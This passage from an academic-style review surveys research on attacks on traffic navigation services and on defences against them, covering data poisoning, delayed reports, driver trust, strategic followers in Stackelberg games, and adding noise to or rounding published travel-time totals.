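Pan and Zhu left defence to later work, which they took up in Pan, Li and Zhu (2022), *On the Resilience of Traffic Networks under Non-Equilibrium Learning*. There, the navigation service uses a learning rule called mirror descent. At every step it observes the travel times and shifts traffic towards faster routes, with a penalty for moving far from the current pattern. In the version they analyse in most detail, the service multiplies the traffic on each route by exp(−η × travel time), where η is the step size, and rescales so that total traffic stays the same.

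With traffic at equilibrium, the attacker misleads the service about the traffic pattern for a single step. The service then continues from the wrong pattern with untampered data. Pan and colleagues prove that after T steps, with high probability, the Beckmann function, which the equilibrium minimises, is at most about T^β above its minimum. This holds even when weather and accidents make travel times random. The exponent β is between −½ and 0 and depends on how fast the step size shrinks. Halving the bound takes about four times as many steps for β near −½ and sixteen times as many for β = −¼.

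In the two-road network, 0.75 of the drivers take road 1 at the honest equilibrium. Suppose an attack makes the service estimate an even split. With a step size of 1, the rule moves the share on road 1 from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73 over the next four steps. A greedy service that moves half of all traffic to the currently faster road overshoots 0.75 and ends up cycling through shares of 0.43, 0.71 and 0.86.

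Pan and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulated evacuation of Sioux Falls. They ran the simulation ten times for 100 steps each and attacked at step 30 by spreading the reported traffic evenly over the routes. The learning service brought the Beckmann function back down within 15 steps, while greedy assignment kept oscillating.

Some attacks take longer to undo. The bound for general attacks grows in inverse proportion to the smallest amount of traffic that the attacker reports on any route in use. Each step multiplies a route's traffic by a limited factor, so a route reported as almost empty recovers slowly, and one reported as completely empty would never recover. The analysis excludes that case.

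The guarantee covers recovery after the false data stop. If they continue, mirror descent settles at the poisoned equilibrium. In that case, a service that learns quickly helps the attacker, because each trial needs fewer follower steps before the total is useful.

### Late data

An attacker can also delay data without falsifying them, for instance by jamming a network. Pan, Li and Zhu (2023), in *Is Stochastic Mirror Descent Vulnerable to Adversarial Delay Attacks?*, let each travel-time report arrive up to d − 1 steps late, so d = 1 means no delay. The service has no information on how old each report is. At each step it sums the reports that have arrived and updates as before.

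The resulting excess of the Beckmann function, averaged over T steps, is at most of order √(d³/T), up to logarithms. It still goes to zero if d grows more slowly than T^(1/3). But with reports up to three steps late (d = 4), the service needs 64 times as many steps for the same guarantee as with on-time reports. This is an upper bound, and Pan and colleagues expect a sharper analysis could improve it. The paper contains no simulation, so the loss on an actual road network could be much smaller.

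### When drivers stop believing the guidance

Drivers can measure how long a trip took. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) builds this into a 200-day simulation. Each driver's expected travel time for a route combines memory, recent experience and the service's guidance, which is weighted in proportion to trust. Trust falls on days when the guidance is wrong by more than six minutes on average and rises on days when it is more accurate. A failure counts five times as much as a success, and old evidence fades by 5% a day.

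The drivers belong to three groups. Connected vehicles make up 10% and can put a weight of up to 0.9 on guidance. App users make up 60%, with a weight of up to 0.7, and the remaining 30% rely mostly on experience. Between days 51 and 100, an attacker understates by a fixed percentage the travel time of every route through any of ten central roads, so drivers crowd onto those roads.

The table shows how much the attack raises the total travel time on Sioux Falls, compared with the days before it.

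| Understatement | Increase if trust never changes | Increase if trust responds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

When the attacker understates travel times by 30%, the errors stay within the drivers' tolerance, so trust does not fall and offers almost no protection. At 70%, falling trust removes about 91% of the damage. The threshold is near 50%. If the attacker understated times by 100%, the average error on the first day would be 536 seconds, so the tolerance of six minutes (360 seconds) alone would put the threshold at 67%. The actual threshold is probably lower because the attack draws more drivers onto the misreported routes, which raises the average error.

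The protection also takes time to work. At 100%, the increase peaks at 54% before trust collapses. On a larger network, Anaheim in California, trust removes about 85% of the damage at 70%. At 30% it seems to remove 46%, but the effect there is about the size of the network's ordinary fluctuations.

Ka and Ukkusuri find that connected vehicles increase the damage. With an understatement of 70% and constant trust, raising their share from zero to 100% increases the damage from 29% to 67%. When trust responds, the damage rises only from 2.5% to 5.3%, because the vehicles that rely most on guidance also abandon it fastest.

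These percentages are not comparable with Pan and Zhu's ratio of 3.6. Ka and Ukkusuri measure against ordinary traffic, not the optimum, and their attacker falsifies only ten roads and does not learn. They took the trust parameters from the literature rather than estimating them from real drivers. Nobody knows whether real drivers have a tolerance of six minutes or twenty.

Against such drivers, the damage rises with the understatement up to the threshold and then drops, so a learning attacker who observed totals would settle just below the threshold. On Sioux Falls, the damage would then be roughly 6% to 16%. Trust therefore limits but does not eliminate the damage from a persistent attack.

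Trust also violates an assumption behind the gradient estimates so far, which treat L(θ) as a function of the current report alone. With trust, the outcome also depends on past reports. In the simulation with a 100% understatement, traffic returned to normal as soon as the attack stopped, but trust took about 77 days to recover. If an attacker's probe crosses the threshold, its later trials are no longer reliable, because drivers who have stopped listening produce a low total whatever the attacker reports. Waiting 77 days after each of the 18 trials in a round would take almost four years.

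This protection harms honest users. During those 77 days the guidance is correct again, but drivers ignore much of it, so fewer will comply when a city has to redirect traffic around an accident. Ka and Ukkusuri call this a hidden vulnerability window because travel times look normal. They recommend that operators monitor the gap between predicted and actual travel times and the share of drivers who follow guidance, in addition to total delay.

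### Followers who mislead the leader

Distrustful drivers only ignore the leader. Followers who know what the leader wants can do more, because their actions affect the outcomes the leader learns from. Yu and Chen (2024) give a small example in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*. The leader chooses A or B, and the follower sees the choice and responds with X or Y. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

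| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays B | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

A follower who always takes the better payoff answers both A and B with X. The leader then earns 0.3 from A and 0.2 from B, so it learns to play A, and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower instead answers A with Y, it lowers its own payoff by 0.05 each time, but the leader now earns only 0.1 from A and learns to play B. The follower then answers B with X and gets 1 in every round.

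In the general method, the follower picks the outcome it likes best and answers every other action of the leader with whatever hurts the leader most. If the leader would still prefer another action, the follower moves on to its next favourite outcome. Yu and Chen prove that this is the follower's best fixed strategy against a leader who uses a no-regret learning algorithm. In simulated games with five actions on each side and average payoffs between 0 and 1, a follower using this method earned about 0.22 more per round than one who always took the highest payoff available. In a separate experiment, a follower who had to learn the leader's payoffs from noisy observations gained about 0.3.

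The method requires the follower to know the leader's payoffs. A follower who sees only its own payoffs can do no better than respond honestly. Drivers who suspect an attack may guess that the attacker wants delay, but a single driver is too small a part of the traffic to change the total.

A coordinated group of drivers can be large enough to affect traffic across a network. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (Jamróz and Kucharski, 2025) studies fleets of self-driving cars, or subscribers of one navigation service, whose controller assigns their routes after the other drivers have chosen. In one case, the fleet aims to minimise the total travel time of all drivers. If the other drivers have not already put more cars on any route than the optimum allows, the fleet can choose routes that bring the whole network to that optimum.

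This can defeat the attacker in the two-road network. Suppose half the drivers belong to the fleet, which knows the true travel times, and the other half believe the reports. Whenever the attacker adds a false delay to road 2, all the believers take road 1. The fleet sends a quarter of its cars to road 1 and the rest to road 2, which produces the optimal split of 0.625 and 0.375. The total delay is then 0.71875, compared with 0.75 under honest reports, however large the false delay is. If the fleet drives normally while the reports are honest, every trial appears to reduce the delay. The attacker's estimate then contains only the distortion term, which leads the attacker back to the honest report.

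This slows the fleet's own cars. During a trial their average travel time is 0.8125, about 8% longer than at the honest equilibrium, while the believers' is only 0.625. The fleet also has to know which routes the other drivers will choose before it assigns its own cars. Jamróz and Kucharski call this assumption hardly realistic in full, but a reasonable approximation where people take many days to react. The attacker would have trouble noticing such a fleet. Jamróz and Kucharski prove that an observer who knows the traffic on every route, the fleet's size and its objective can work out the fleet's routes if that objective gives more weight to the fleet's own travel time than to other people's. This is generally impossible if the objective weighs both equally.

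How much can such resistance achieve over time? Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, consider a leader who has to learn one unknown number about a follower from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower knows the leader's learning rule and may deviate from its short-term best response, as long as the expected sum of squared deviations over T rounds stays within a budget C. They show that the leader's regret, its cumulative loss from not knowing the number, grows in the worst case like

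max{log T, min{C, T}}.

With a fixed manipulation budget, the leader's average loss per round still goes to zero. To prevent this, the follower has to keep deviating for as long as the leader keeps learning, so a fleet would have to keep accepting longer trips. Manipulation can also help the leader. In one example, the learning rule is biased and a small amount of manipulation offsets the bias, so the leader's regret falls at first and then rises as the budget grows.

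Leaders can respond too. Auction researchers often have the seller process bids in batches or react with a delay, according to *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022). Bidders who value present gains over future ones then have less reason to distort their bids. An attacker could also wait before acting on what it learned, although this takes time. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) proves that a leader can gain from learning even when the follower is fully strategic.

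Learning alone does not protect followers either. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a follower who uses UCB1, a standard rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried options to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. A leader who knows both players' payoffs and sees the follower's averages and counts can distort these and then exploit them. A navigation service with a predictable learning rule might have the same weakness.

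### Making the totals less useful

An attacker who learns from totals must either find them published or measure them. A defender can therefore add noise to the published totals, delay them or make them coarser, and each change affects the attacker differently.

Noise increases the number of samples the attacker needs, as the earlier bound showed. The table repeats the earlier two-road example, in which the attacker subtracts the exact L(0), with larger random variation in the total.

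| Variation in the total | Trials with r = 0.1 | Trials with the best radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 12 |
| 5% | 229 | 60 |
| 10% | 904 | 120 |

With a fixed radius, the cost grows roughly with the square of the noise. An attacker who can enlarge its probes escapes much of this, but the best radius at 10% noise is 0.39, which means falsifying the delay by half of a normal trip time. Drivers and operators are more likely to notice such a probe. Noise and distrust therefore work well together, because noise pushes the attacker towards larger probes and distrust punishes them. If detection limits the radius to r, even a perfect baseline leaves the attacker with about

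m = n²σ²/(r²ε²)

trials per gradient in the general bound. For the 5,776 entries of F, with noise of σ = 0.01 and r = ε = 0.1, this is 33 million.

Planners use the same totals. Suppose a city wants to know whether new traffic signals cut total travel time by 1%, and needs a standard error of half a percent. It has to average four days of data with 1% noise and 100 days with 5% noise. This is the same 25-fold increase in observations that an attacker with a fixed radius faces. But the planner compares only two settings, while the attacker compares thousands of directions, so noise that inconveniences the planner can make the attack impractical. The defender should add noise to each day's total once and never redraw it, since an attacker who could request the same total repeatedly with fresh noise would average the noise away.

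Delaying the published totals hinders an attacker much less, because an attacker who updates in batches can run all the trials of a round before seeing any results. If each trial takes a day, publishing the totals a week late lengthens a round of 18 trials to 25 days and leaves the number of samples unchanged. For larger rounds the effect is negligible. The same delay in the data that a navigation service uses for routing can do serious harm, as the factor of d³ showed. A defender who delays anything should delay the published totals, not the travel times.

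Publishing weekly averages instead of daily totals also protects less than it seems to. The attacker has to hold each probe for a week, so it gets a seventh as many outcomes, but averaging also cuts the variance of each outcome to a seventh. If random variation is the main obstacle, the attacker needs as many days as it would with daily totals.

Rounding can stop the attacker completely, at least in a network without randomness. In the two-road network, the total is 0.764 with a false delay of 0.05 and 0.739 with a false delay of −0.05. Both become 0.75 when rounded to the nearest 0.05, so the attacker sees no effect. Repeating the trials does not help, so the attacker would have to use larger probes. Rounding works even better with thousands of parameters, because a random probe of a given size changes the total much less.

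If total traffic fluctuates by 5% from day to day, it sometimes crosses a rounding boundary, and a harmful report makes this happen more often. An attacker can then recover the slope almost exactly by averaging many rounded totals. Rounding therefore helps only if the steps are large compared with the natural variation, but a city that publishes such coarse figures can hardly measure its own progress.

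All of these measures assume that the attacker needs to learn, but Ka and Ukkusuri's attacker selected its ten roads from the public layout of the network and never observed an outcome. With an understatement of 30%, it raised total travel time by about 6%, and trust did not fall. When Ka and Ukkusuri chose the ten roads at random, the attack had no measurable effect. Less informative totals would not have prevented any of the damage from the targeted attack, so operators would still have to check the reports.
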